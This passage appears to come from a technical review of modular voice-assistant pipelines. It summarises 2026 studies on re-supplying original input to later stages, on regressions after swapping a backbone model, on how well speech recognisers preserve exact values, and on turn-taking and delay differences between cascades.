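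A simpler repair is to give a later module the original input again. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) tested this on mathematics problems, using chains that lose information between the first and second stages. With one model, giving the problem to the second stage again recovered 23.5 of a possible 25 points of accuracy, while giving it to the first stage again lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. This fits the earlier experiment in which an incomplete state harmed a dialogue policy less when the policy also received the user's sentence. In a voice cascade, the later module would need the audio as well as the transcript.

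### Replacing one model and keeping the rest

Replacing a model in one of these chains can take a single line of code, since the new model also reads and writes text. But the other modules and prompts may still depend on how the old model behaved, as in older pipelines.

*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measured how changing the model, but not the prompt, affects judgements of whether search results are relevant. A newer version of Gemini Flash Lite was more accurate overall, but it misjudged 5.7% of the cases that the old version had judged correctly. The researchers suspect that prompts with a fixed series of steps are especially fragile, because a small change in one step can alter the final judgement. That would be a concern for an agent following a flow chart, although the study did not test dialogue.

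Speech recognisers with similar word error rates can differ in how well they preserve the exact values a task needs. Zhong and Bezzam (2026), in *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard*, compared Whisper with Nvidia's Parakeet on 300 recordings from workplaces. Both got about 10% of words wrong, but Whisper preserved 87.31% of exact values such as phone numbers and file paths, while Parakeet preserved 78.81%. If a task needs three such values and the errors are independent, Whisper would get all three right about 67% of the time and Parakeet about 49%.

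A better language model can also worsen turn-taking. Two of the cascades in *EVA-Bench* used the same recogniser, but one used GPT-5.4 and the other the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. The system with the larger model completed 61% of tasks, compared with 47% for the other, but scored only 0.28 on turn-taking, compared with 0.58. The systems also used different synthesisers, so the language model may not account for the whole difference.

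*X-Talk* changed one component at a time but measured only delay. Replies took longer when a smaller model from the same family replaced the 30-billion-parameter language model. For a five-second question in Chinese, the delay rose from 0.28 to 0.81 seconds. The smaller model was more likely to call a tool before answering, for example to change the emotion in the system's voice, and the user had to wait for the call to finish.
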